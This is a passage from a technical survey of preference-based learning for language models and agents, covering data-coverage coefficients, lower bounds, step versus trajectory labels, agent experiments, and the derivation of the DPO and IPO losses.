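The last step holds because $\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[(\pi/\mu)^2]$ and $\mathcal{C}^{\pi}$ both equal the sum of $\pi^2/\mu$ over all responses. For a linear reward with $d$ features, the average squared error on the data shrinks in proportion to $d/n$. The error in the policy's average reward therefore shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi}d/n}$, so the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $\mathcal{C}^{\pi}$.

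The weakest condition is that the data cover a policy's features rather than its individual responses. It can hold even when the ratio is infinite, but it relies on an assumption about how rewards depend on features.

### Coverage in the debugging example

The table gives both coefficients for several policies. In each case the sampling policy is the SFT model, which writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01.

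| Policy | Largest ratio | Average coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 1 | 1 |
| Always A | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Always B | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Optimal for β = 1 | 10.8 | 2.2 |
| Optimal for β = 0.5 | 53.7 | 29.2 |
| Always C | 100 | 100 |

The optimal policy for $\beta=1$ writes C nearly 11 times as often as the SFT model does, but C is only 11% of its output, so the policy's average coefficient is 2.2. Halving $\beta$ makes C more than half of the output and raises the average coefficient to 29. Based on the average coefficient, a guarantee against the policy that always writes C needs about 46 times as many comparisons as an equally accurate guarantee against the optimal policy for $\beta=1$.

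The all-policy coverage constant is 100 here, because the worst case is a policy that always writes C. The KL-ball coverage constant depends on the radius. The optimal policy for $\beta=1$ has a KL divergence of 0.27 from the SFT model. At that radius the constant is about 15, because some policies in the ball write C about 15 times as often as the SFT model does. At a radius of 1 the constant is about 36.

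A developer who collects 100 pairs has sampled 200 responses. The chance that none of them is C is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. With 1,000 pairs, the chance falls to about two in a billion. But if the SFT model wrote C once in a million attempts, 100 pairs would miss it 99.98% of the time, and even 500,000 pairs would miss it 37% of the time.

### Why no algorithm can do without coverage

Suppose the dataset contains no C, and there are two possible worlds. In both, A has a reward of 0 and B has a reward of 1, but C has a reward of 3 in the first world and −1 in the second. Labellers compare only A and B, so the labels have the same probabilities in both worlds. Any algorithm that learns from these labels must therefore behave the same way in both.

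Let $p$ be the probability that the resulting policy writes C. In the first world, C is better than every other response by at least 2, so the policy falls short of the best possible average reward by at least $2(1-p)$. In the second world, B is the best response and C is worse by 2, so the shortfall is at least $2p$. The two shortfalls add up to at least 2, so at least one is 1 or more. More labels on A and B, a better optimiser or a larger reward model would not help.

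This conclusion is only slightly weaker when the sampling policy occasionally writes C. A dataset of 100 pairs lacks C 13% of the time, so any algorithm has an expected shortfall of at least 0.13 in one of the two worlds. For C to be unlikely to be missing, the number of pairs must be on the order of 1 divided by the probability of C. This reciprocal is the coverage coefficient of the policy that always writes C.

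The argument shows that no algorithm can compete with the best policy in both worlds, but an algorithm may still compete with a policy that the data cover. For example, an algorithm that always writes B matches the best covered response in both worlds, although it misses C in the world where C is good.

### How the cost grows with poor coverage

Published lower bounds follow the same reasoning but quantify the effect of poor coverage more exactly. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) analyse Online DPO, which adds a newly labelled pair from the current policy in each round, on a problem with only two possible responses. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy that produces the better response so rarely that Online DPO may never discover it, a problem shared by DPO on a fixed dataset. With at least some fixed probability,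 every policy Online DPO produces in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls short of the optimal regularised reward by at least 1/8. That is about 260 rounds for $\beta=0.02$ and about 134,000 for $\beta=0.01$.

The number of rounds depends on $\beta$ because $\beta$ limits the ratio of the optimal policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. When rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, this ratio is at most $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, so a small $\beta$ allows the optimal policy to depend on responses that the reference policy almost never generates.

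Xie and colleagues' result leaves open whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid the cost. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, address this by considering every algorithm that obtains its responses by sampling from a model. Their algorithms may choose which responses to have scored and may adapt to earlier scores. In the hard case there is one prompt and one hidden response with a high reward, and the base model rarely writes it. Let $C$ be the largest ratio of the optimal regularised policy to the base model. When the responses have enough features, any algorithm must either request scores for at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples of order

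$$\min\big\{C,\;e^{1/(2\beta)}\big\}.$$

When there are many features, the algorithm has almost no chance of guessing the right direction in which to change the model, so it has to keep sampling from the base model until it draws the hidden response.

This bound applies to the number of responses sampled, not the number of labels. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that works in two phases. It first draws many responses but requests scores only for pairs whose features differ enough from those it has already scored, and then it explores adaptively. The number of scores it needs doesn't grow with $C$. In the standard fixed dataset, by contrast, people label every pair that the developer samples, so needing more samples also means needing more labels. The theorem uses numerical rewards, but Foster and colleagues describe the setting as closely related to learning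 from preferences.

Both results show how much sampling it takes, in the worst case, to find the good response at all. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a lower bound on how quickly the error can fall once that response has been found.

### How features can cover an unseen response

The two-worlds argument works because C's reward can change without affecting the rewards of A and B. If responses share features, this may be impossible. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses whose features are

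$$\phi(y_1)=(1,0),\qquad \phi(y_2)=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12),\qquad \phi(y_3)=(0,1).$$

Let the first feature be the share of an answer devoted to code and the second the share devoted to explanation. The dataset compares only the first two answers: all code, and half code with half explanation. The reward is $\theta_1$ times the first feature plus $\theta_2$ times the second. The gap between the two sampled answers is

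$$r(y_2)-r(y_1)=\tfrac12(\theta_2-\theta_1),$$

and the gap between the unseen answer and the second is also

$$r(y_3)-r(y_2)=\tfrac12(\theta_2-\theta_1).$$

If labellers prefer the mixed answer to pure code 73% of the time, the first gap is 1, and so is the second. The model then predicts that labellers would prefer pure explanation to the mixed answer 73% of the time and to pure code 88% of the time, although no one has compared pure explanation with either.

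To measure this kind of coverage, recall the matrix $\Sigma_D$, the average of $zz^\top$ over the feature differences $z$ in the dataset. Let $\Sigma_\pi$ be the same average over pairs in which $\pi$ writes one response and $\mu$ the other. The coefficient, which researchers call a relative condition number, is

$$\mathcal{C}_{\phi}^{\pi}=\max_{u}\frac{u^\top\Sigma_\pi u}{u^\top\Sigma_D u}.$$

Here $u$ is a possible error in the learned weights. The ratio measures how much larger the squared error in a reward gap can be for the new policy's responses than for those in the dataset. If the sampling policy writes the first two answers equally often, the policy that always writes the third has an infinite density ratio but a feature coefficient of only 5. The dataset contains no comparison in the direction (1, 1) and needs none, because every answer's features add up to 1, so no two answers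 differ in that direction.

Jiang and Xie give the general form of this coefficient and show that estimating one policy's average reward requires even less coverage, only in the direction of the policy's average features. Kim and colleagues likewise note that the feature coverage coefficient can be far smaller than the largest density ratio, and may grow polynomially where the ratio grows exponentially.

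Song and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning with a learned reward raised the probability of the best response, even as the preferred responses in the dataset became less likely. They then removed the features, gave each of 500 responses an independent reward and generated comparisons among only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses, although the data contained no evidence about which of them were good.

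The first simulation succeeds because its rewards are linear in the features. In the coding example, this could easily be false. A programmer may want some explanation but still need the code, and so prefer the mixed answer to either extreme. Comparing the first two answers can't reveal this. A third feature for answers without any code would let the model represent this preference, but that feature is zero for both sampled answers, so the data don't determine its weight. The feature coefficient becomes infinite, and the two-worlds argument applies again.

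Feature coverage therefore makes up for missing data by assuming that features relate to reward in the same way for unseen responses as for sampled ones. The dataset can't test this assumption where it has no responses. A small set of features is easier to cover but more likely to leave out something that affects reward.

### Do SFT models cover good answers?

A language model gives every response a positive probability, because its softmax function gives every token a positive probability. Huang and colleagues therefore assume, without loss of generality, that the reference policy has full support. The ratio of any policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's is then finite, unless the developer samples with a setting that discards unlikely tokens.

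But a finite ratio can still be far too large, because the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If a comparator gives each token 1.1 times the SFT model's probability, the ratio after 500 tokens is about $5\times10^{20}$. With a factor of 1.01, it is about 145. The ratio for a long response stays moderate only if the two policies give very similar probabilities to most of its tokens.

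This calculation is too pessimistic for many tasks, because a comparator doesn't have to write one particular string. Let $G$ be the set of good responses to a prompt, and let the comparator be the SFT model conditioned on its response being in $G$. For each response in $G$, the ratio is $1/\mu(G)$, where $\mu(G)$ is the total probability that the SFT model writes a good response. If C stands for a thousand different phrasings of the correct diagnosis, and the SFT model has a total probability of 1% of writing any of them, this comparator has a coefficient of 100 however long the answers are. Foster and colleagues cite several studies of tasks where a program can check the answer, in which repeated sampling from existing models produced correct responses often enough to indicate favourable coverage.

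A trained policy can still move far outside the region that its reference policy covers. Song and colleagues used DPO to train models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. The trained policies had average KL divergences of about 45 and 69 from their SFT models. The average coefficient is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ by Jensen's inequality, so it was above $10^{19}$ in both cases. These figures measure distance from the reference policy rather than from the mixture of policies that generated the dataset, but they are so large that good coverage of the trained policies' exact responses is implausible, and any success would have to come from shared features.

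Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measured coverage directly on an artificial graph-reasoning task, where they knew the probability of every target response. Their measure, the coverage profile, is the share of responses drawn from the target distribution that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to produce than the target is. During ordinary next-token training, the KL divergence from the target to the model kept falling, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage also predicted better than KL divergence whether at least one of $N$ sampled answers would be correct. The SFT checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore not be the one that best covers good answers.

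Their results on length are more encouraging. In trained models, the KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, but the coverage profile did not grow. The divergence adds up small differences at every token, whereas the profile counts only responses that the model seriously underproduces. The experiment involved neither human preferences nor a preference dataset, so it shows that long responses can have good coverage but doesn't establish that they do in RLHF.

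Chen and colleagues stress that coverage can't be estimated in general, because calculating it requires the target's probabilities. For human preferences, the target is usually the optimal policy, which depends on the unknown reward. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) still treats measuring a reference policy's quality as a challenge. It lists several competing coverage conditions and raises the question of whether a comparator is needed at all.

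A developer can estimate $\mu(G)$ for a prompt by sampling responses and having people mark the good ones. If 3 out of 300 are good, the coefficient of the comparator that writes only good responses is roughly 100. If none are good, $\mu(G)$ is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce at least one good response 95% of the time. The coefficient is then probably above 100, but the sample gives no upper limit.

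## Comparing whole trajectories instead of single steps

The coverage coefficients so far treat a complete response as a single action. An agent, however, runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, perhaps dozens of times. When a labeller compares two such runs, the label applies to each run as a whole, so it doesn't show which step made one run better. The preferred run may also contain bad steps. Working out how much each step contributed is called credit assignment.

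A dataset that covers each step of the desired behaviour, but not the whole sequence, may be enough. This depends on how the rewards for single steps combine and on which policy produced the trajectories.

### Coverage per step and per trajectory

Let $H$ be the number of steps in a trajectory, called the horizon. Let $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there, and let $d^\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that it produces the whole trajectory $\tau$. The step and trajectory coefficients are

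$$C_{\text{step}}^{\pi}=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)},\qquad C_{\text{traj}}^{\pi}=\max_{\tau}\frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\mu}(\tau)}.$$

Theorists often call the step version state–action coverage. It never exceeds the trajectory version, because the probability of a state and action is the sum of the probabilities of the trajectories that pass through them. The environment's probabilities cancel in the trajectory ratio, leaving the product of $\pi(a_h\mid s_h)/\mu(a_h\mid s_h)$ over the steps.

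Suppose a debugging agent takes ten steps, and at each one it either reads the logs or runs the tests. The sampling policy chooses between them with a coin flip each time, and the comparator always reads the logs. The step coefficient is 2, but the trajectory coefficient is $2^{10}=1{,}024$. With 30 steps it would be over a billion. A dataset of 100 pairs contains 200 ten-step runs, so at any given step, about 100 of them read the logs. Yet there is an 82% chance that no run reads the logs at every step.

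Zhan and colleagues state that the trajectory coefficient can equal the step coefficient raised to the power of the horizon. In the example in their proof, the trajectory coefficient is infinite because the comparator's trajectory never appears in the data.

### When step coverage fails

Zhan and colleagues also prove that step coverage alone doesn't guarantee that an algorithm can learn a good policy from trajectory labels. A two-step version of the debugging agent illustrates their construction. In half of the runs in the dataset, the agent reads the logs and then runs the tests, and in the other half it runs the tests first. Each action appears half the time at each step, so the step coefficient is at most 2 for any comparator.

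In one possible world, reading the logs earns a reward of 1 at either step and running the tests earns nothing. In another, the rewards are reversed. Every run in the dataset contains one of each action, so its total reward is 1 in both worlds. Labellers therefore have no reason to prefer either kind of run, and they choose each with probability 1/2 in both worlds.

The best policy reads the logs twice in the first world and runs the tests twice in the second, earning a total of 2 in each world. But any single policy's average total rewards in the two worlds add up to 2, because each action earns 1 in exactly one of them. Its shortfalls add up to 4 - 2 = 2, so it falls short by at least 1 in one of the worlds. More labels would not help, so the lower bound in Zhan and colleagues' theorem does not shrink as the dataset grows.

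A further theorem of theirs shows that dependence on the trajectory coefficient is unavoidable in their general setting, where the reward can be any function of the whole trajectory. In the hard case, the dataset contains only two trajectories. One is rare, with probability $1/C$, and its reward is slightly above or below that of the other. Only pairs that compare the two are informative, and these make up about $2/C$ of the dataset. For large $n$, every algorithm has a worst-case shortfall of order at least

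$$\sqrt{\frac{C-1}{n}},$$

where $C$ limits the trajectory coefficient. With $C=1{,}024$, only about one pair in 500 carries any information. Zhan and colleagues' own algorithm nearly matches this bound, so in the worst case the number of pairs has to grow in proportion to the trajectory coefficient.

### When step coverage is enough

The two-step example depends on an odd pattern in the data, in which the agent's second action is always the opposite of its first. A Markov policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone, could not produce this pattern here, because the state at the second step doesn't record what the agent did at the first. If the agent instead flipped a coin at each step, it would read the logs twice in a quarter of the runs and run the tests twice in another quarter. Labellers would prefer one of these kinds of run to the other, and we could tell from their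 labels which world the labels came from.

The ten-step agent benefits in the same way. If its total reward is the sum of its step rewards, the labels only have to determine how much better or worse reading the logs is than running the tests at each of the ten steps. This reward is linear with one feature per step, so the feature coefficient from the previous section applies. For the policy that always reads the logs, the feature coefficient is 5.5, compared with a trajectory coefficient of 1,024. For the two-step dataset with opposite actions, the feature coefficient is infinite.

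Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general version for additive rewards and data from a Markov policy. Let $f(\tau)$ be the learned reward model's total error on a trajectory, the sum of its errors at each step. Up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[f(\tau)^2\big]\lesssim H^3\,C_{\text{step}}^{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[f(\tau)^2\big].$$

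This is surprising because a small total error doesn't imply small errors at each step. In the dataset with opposite actions, for example, an error of +1 at one step cancels an error of −1 at another. The proof uses the fact that a Markov policy's next actions don't depend on how it reached its current state, so the data combine different routes into a state with different routes out of it. If the accumulated error varied a lot between routes into a frequently visited state, the total error would also vary and couldn't be small on most trajectories. The errors accumulated before and after each such state must therefore be nearly constant across routes. Step coverage ensures that the comparator also mostly visits these states, so its total error is small.

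The bound grows polynomially with the horizon instead of exponentially, but it is no improvement for short trajectories. With a step coefficient of 2 and ten steps, $H^3C_{\text{step}}^\pi$ is 2,000, which is larger than $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. With 30 steps it is 54,000, while $2^{30}$ is more than a billion. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) uses a sharper inequality for the average error, with a factor of only $H\,C_{\text{step}}^\pi$, which is 20 for the ten-step agent.

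Both papers extend their results to preferences under the Bradley–Terry model. Jia and colleagues' main guarantees require step coverage of every policy considered, and they prove one for DPO as well as for learning with a separate reward model. The DPO guarantee also assumes deterministic transitions and a limit on how far any policy's trajectory probabilities can depart from the reference policy's. Ren and Xie need step coverage of only the optimal policy. With step rewards between 0 and 1, the leading term in their bound on the shortfall is of order

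$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}^{\pi^*}}{n}},$$

multiplied by a constant that depends on the preference model. Their algorithm also learns a value function, which estimates future reward, and the proof assumes that the chosen class of value functions is rich enough.

These results are compatible with the lower bounds because they restrict both the reward and the data.

| Result | Reward | Source of the trajectories | Conclusion |
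|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, first lower bound | Sum of step rewards | Any distribution, including linked actions | Step coverage is not enough |
| Zhan and colleagues, second lower bound | Any function of the trajectory | Any distribution | The cost grows with the trajectory coefficient |
| Jia and colleagues | Sum of step rewards | A Markov policy | Step coverage of all policies is enough |
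| Ren and Xie | Sum of step rewards | A Markov policy | Step coverage of the optimal policy is enough |

The positive results apply to text but offer almost no improvement there, because a language model's state is all the text so far. The state before the last token already contains nearly the whole trajectory, so, as Jia and colleagues note, the step coefficient essentially reduces to the trajectory coefficient. The same is true of an agent that keeps a full transcript of its work in its context. The results help most when different histories lead to the same state, as when a robot arm reaches the same position by different routes.

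### What a single label costs

Even with good step coverage, replacing the reward at every step with one label for the whole trajectory can increase the number of trajectories needed. Ren and Xie quantify this increase for numerical labels, where each trajectory comes with a noisy score of its total reward. An algorithm may need on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, compared with a known lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ when the data include every step's reward. This extra factor of $H$ arises even in a simple chain with two actions, deterministic transitions and a step coefficient of at most 2. Ren and Xie's preference guarantee has the same leading dependence on the horizon, but their matching lower bound applies only to numerical scores.

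The number of labelled trajectories needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps $H$ if a trajectory's reward is not a sum of step rewards. Suppose a run succeeds only if all $H$ actions are correct, like the digits of a combination lock. Almost every sampled run fails, and a failed run reveals little about which action was wrong. Ren and Xie prove that, in the worst case, getting the expected shortfall below 1/8 takes at least $2^{H-2}$ labelled trajectories, even with a step coefficient of at most 2. That is 256 for ten steps and about 268 million for 30. Many agent tasks are easier because an agent can notice a failed command and try another, but a single label for success or failure can still omit much of what happened in the run.

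### Comparing single actions

Labellers can avoid some of the credit-assignment problem by comparing two actions in the same state. Zhan and colleagues analyse this kind of label for additive rewards. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The probability of preferring $a_1$ to $a_0$ is

$$\Phi\big(Q^*(s,a_1)-Q^*(s,a_0)\big).$$

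The difference stays the same if we subtract the value of the best action in that state from both terms, so the labels are comparisons of the actions' advantages. The advantage is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. The learning algorithm estimates the advantages from the labels and, in each state, chooses the action with the highest estimate.

This choice is most likely to be wrong when two actions are almost equally good. The guarantee therefore needs a soft-margin condition, which limits how often near-ties occur. In the states the optimal policy visits, the chance that an action is worse than the best one by a positive amount smaller than $g$ must be at most $(g/g_0)^m$, for some positive constants $g_0$ and $m$. A larger $m$ means fewer near-ties. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed for a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon^{-(m+2)/m}$.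 Halving the shortfall takes eight times as many labels if $m=1$ and four times as many if $m=2$. It takes only twice as many if there is always a clear gap between the best action and the rest.

Comparing actions also reduces the problem of near-certain preferences. If each of ten steps can earn a reward of up to 1, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by 10, and at that difference the inverse slope of the logistic function is about 22,000. If a single action never changes the expected future reward by more than 1, the inverse slope is at most about 5.

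In return, the data have to include the states that the optimal policy visits. One of the two compared actions must be optimal often enough, and the other should range over all available actions. The bound on the shortfall is also proportional to the number of actions, so it suits a choice between four tools much better than a choice between 50,000 tokens. The labels are hard for people to give, too. Someone comparing "read the logs" with "run the tests" has to judge what an ideal agent would achieve after each, not which action looks more sensible on its own.

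Jia and colleagues study how to get step-level rewards without step-level labels by running a policy many times from the same intermediate state and recording the outcomes. They prove that replacing the true step rewards with any policy's advantages doesn't change which policy is optimal. Expected future rewards lack this guarantee, and using them as step rewards can produce a worse policy. The method needs new runs and a way to score them, so it can't be used with a fixed preference dataset alone.

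### Unknown environments

The discussion so far concerns how well the data reveal rewards. An agent may also be uncertain about what its actions will do. For example, even a perfect reward model cannot rank two plans if no one knows whether restarting the server will clear the fault or delete the evidence.

Zhan and colleagues handle this by estimating the environment's transition probabilities from the same trajectories. This adds a second term to the bound on the shortfall, with its own coverage coefficient. Because the environment responds to one action at a time, this coefficient measures how well the data cover the comparator's states and actions at each step, even if the reward depends on the whole trajectory. A dataset can therefore meet one coverage requirement and fail the other.

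Text generation doesn't have this second requirement. When a language model writes a token, the next state is the old text plus that token, so there are no dynamics to learn. Tool use makes the next state uncertain again, because a search adds its result to the agent's context and the agent can't fully predict that result.

### Experiments in simulated control

Much of the experimental work on trajectory comparisons uses simulated robots. For example, Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, build preference datasets from recorded control trajectories with synthetic rather than human labels.

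*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an algorithm can learn from just ten labelled pairs per task. Each pair consists of two 50-step segments from a fixed pool of unlabelled trajectories. A reward model trained on the ten labels assigns a reward to every step in the pool, and a standard offline algorithm then trains a policy on the result. Although the pool is fixed, each answer influences the choice of the next pair, so this is not quite a fixed preference dataset.

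Yang and colleagues' method, OPRIDE, trains several reward models and a value function for each. It selects the pair of trajectories for which the value functions' estimates of relative value differ most, and it discounts future reward more heavily where the functions' estimates differ. They compare it with two methods from 2023. OPRL, by Shin and colleagues, selects pairs on which its reward models' predictions differ. Preference Transformer uses a transformer network to improve credit assignment. On ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, OPRL averages 30 and Preference Transformer 31, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. OPRIDE's ten scores average 67, although the paper prints an average of 65.3. On six maze-navigation tasks, OPRL averages 27, Preference Transformer 50 and OPRIDE 57.

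Yang and colleagues report a more revealing comparison on seven Meta-World tasks. They set every reward to zero, so the offline algorithm's only information about the goal comes from the trajectories.

| Task | All rewards zero | OPRL | Preference Transformer | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee-push | 7.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 16.4 | 30.2 | 50.3 |
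| Push | 57.5 | 10.6 | 16.7 | 59.1 |
| Push-wall | 81.9 | 7.4 | 74.8 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 78.5 |

On six of the seven tasks, both older methods do worse than using zero reward. Ten labels on segments of 50 steps leave most step rewards undetermined, and a policy trained on badly estimated rewards can do worse than one that mostly imitates the data. A high score also isn't always evidence of learning from preferences, since on Push, OPRIDE's labels add less than two points to the zero-reward score.

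How pairs are chosen matters a great deal on some tasks. On a peg-insertion task, OPRIDE scores 79.0 with its own selection method, but only 13.8 with randomly chosen pairs and 9.7 with pairs chosen by disagreement between reward models. Yang and colleagues explain that reward models may disagree most about actions the best policy would never take, and labels on those actions don't help find that policy. On a simpler reaching task, all three methods score between 83 and 88.

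### Experiments with research agents

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, apply trajectory comparisons to a language-model agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code. A stronger model needs about 11 tool calls on average to answer the questions they generate. They first fine-tune Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 33,000 successful trajectories from other models. The fine-tuned model then attempts each task several times, and another language model scores each attempt for logical consistency, factual correctness and overall quality, so no person has to label the preference pairs.

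Zhou and colleagues pair each of the two highest-scoring attempts at a task with each of the two lowest, which gives up to four pairs per task. They keep only the pairs whose scores differ, about 21,000 in total, and train on them with DPO. Accuracy rises on all six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | SFT model | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6% | 51.5% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2% | 26.6% |
| BrowseComp | 10.6% | 12.8% |
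| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7% | 13.8% |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0% | 49.0% |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0% | 61.7% |

This is close to the standard fixed-dataset setting, because the SFT model is both the sampling policy and the reference policy. However, pairing the best attempts with the worst leaves out pairs with similar scores, and the labels come directly from the scores rather than being sampled from a Bradley–Terry model. Each tool result becomes part of the agent's context, so step coverage offers little advantage over trajectory coverage here.

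The gains show that labels on whole runs can improve a long-horizon agent even when no one marks which steps were useful. Zhou and colleagues don't compare these labels with step-level ones, so their experiment can't show how much more the agent would improve with step-level labels. The benefit also varies with model size. For a 4-billion-parameter version, DPO adds 5.9 points on GAIA but only 0.4 on BrowseComp-ZH.

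## Two ways to learn a policy from the pairs

How much coverage an algorithm needs depends on how it turns labelled pairs into a policy. In the reward-model route, described in the background, a developer fits a reward model to the labels, then trains the policy on fresh, unlabelled responses with a KL penalty. The alternative is to train the policy directly on the pairs, as DPO does. Direct training needs no separate reward model and no sampling, so it takes less compute and is simpler to run.

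Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same objective as the reward-model method, and under ideal conditions both produce the same policy. With a fixed dataset, they can produce very different policies because the DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the responses in the pairs.

### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the optimal policy given earlier. Write $\pi_r$ for the policy that is optimal under a reward function $r$, and $Z(x)$ for the constant that makes its probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

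$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

A language model can supply both probabilities, but $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this difficulty because it uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, so subtracting one from the other cancels it:

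$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_r(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right].$$

The last step puts this difference into the reward-model loss, with the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi_r$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

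DPO therefore does fit a reward model, which scores a response as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In the debugging example, the optimal policy for $\beta=1$ implies rewards of −0.62 for A, 0.38 for B and 2.38 for C. Each is $\log Z$, or 0.62, below the true reward, so the gaps of 1 and 2 are exactly right. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be written this way for some policy, up to a constant for each prompt, which preference labels don't determine anyway.

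The gradient of the loss shows what each training step does. Writing $\hat r$ for the implied reward, it is

$$-\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma\big(\hat r(x_i,y_{l,i})-\hat r(x_i,y_{w,i})\big)\Big[\nabla\log\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)-\nabla\log\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)\Big].$$

The bracketed term pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the other response down. The factor in front is larger for pairs that the policy orders wrongly. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference and all implied rewards are zero, and falls to about 0.05 once the preferred response's implied reward exceeds the other's by 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this factor can cause the language model to degenerate.

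Song and colleagues point out that DPO is equivalent to the reward-model route only if the implied reward is right for every possible response. Supervised learning can at best make the average error small on responses like those in the data.

### One label looks like certainty

Most pairs have a single label, so the dataset records a unanimous preference for one response. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the best-fitting reward gap is then infinite, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the weight on the KL penalty. The true preference might be only 80%, but one label isn't enough to distinguish that from 100%.

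Let the margin of a pair be

$$z=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

For a single label, the DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{-\beta z})$, which keeps falling as the margin $z$ grows. Changing $\beta$ changes how fast the loss falls but doesn't create a minimum. The loss on a pair reaches 0.01 at a margin of 4.6 if $\beta=1$ and 46 if $\beta=0.1$. In practice, how large the margin gets depends mostly on how soon the developer stops training.

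In principle the reward-model route has the same flaw, since an infinite reward would overwhelm any KL penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model. The model then underfits the preference labels and its scores stay finite, so the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

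One remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), changes the quantity that the policy maximises. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reward is measured in log-odds, so raising a preference from 98% to 99% adds about as much reward as raising it from 50% to 67%. IPO instead uses the probability that a response beats one drawn from the sampling policy. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so the optimal policy can raise one response's odds against another by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$.

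Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues turn this objective into a squared loss on the pairs. Averaged over the two orders in which a pair can appear, and ignoring a constant, it is

$$\left(z-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Increasing the margin beyond $1/(2\beta)$ now raises the loss. The table compares the best margins for a pair considered on its own, as the share of labellers who choose the same response varies.

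| Share choosing the response | Best margin under DPO | Best margin under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39/β | 0.30/β |
| 99% | 4.60/β | 0.49/β |
| 100% | No finite value | 0.50/β |

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also notes that the squared loss keeps the policy's probability ratios near the reference policy's, while minimising the DPO loss on a finite dataset doesn't.

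### A general family of losses

DPO and IPO differ only in the function they apply to the margin. Agarwal and colleagues use this shared form to analyse many direct methods at once. Each method minimises the sum of $\ell(z_i)$ over the pairs, where the margin $z_i$ compares the policy with some base policy $b$ in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Some methods, such as SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), also add a term that keeps the policy close to the reference.

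| Method | Base policy | Loss on the margin z | Extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Reference policy | $\log(1+e^{-\beta z})$ | None |
| IPO | Reference policy | $(z-m)^2$ | None |
| SLiC | None (b = 1) | $\max\{m-z,0\}$ | Cross-entropy to the reference policy |

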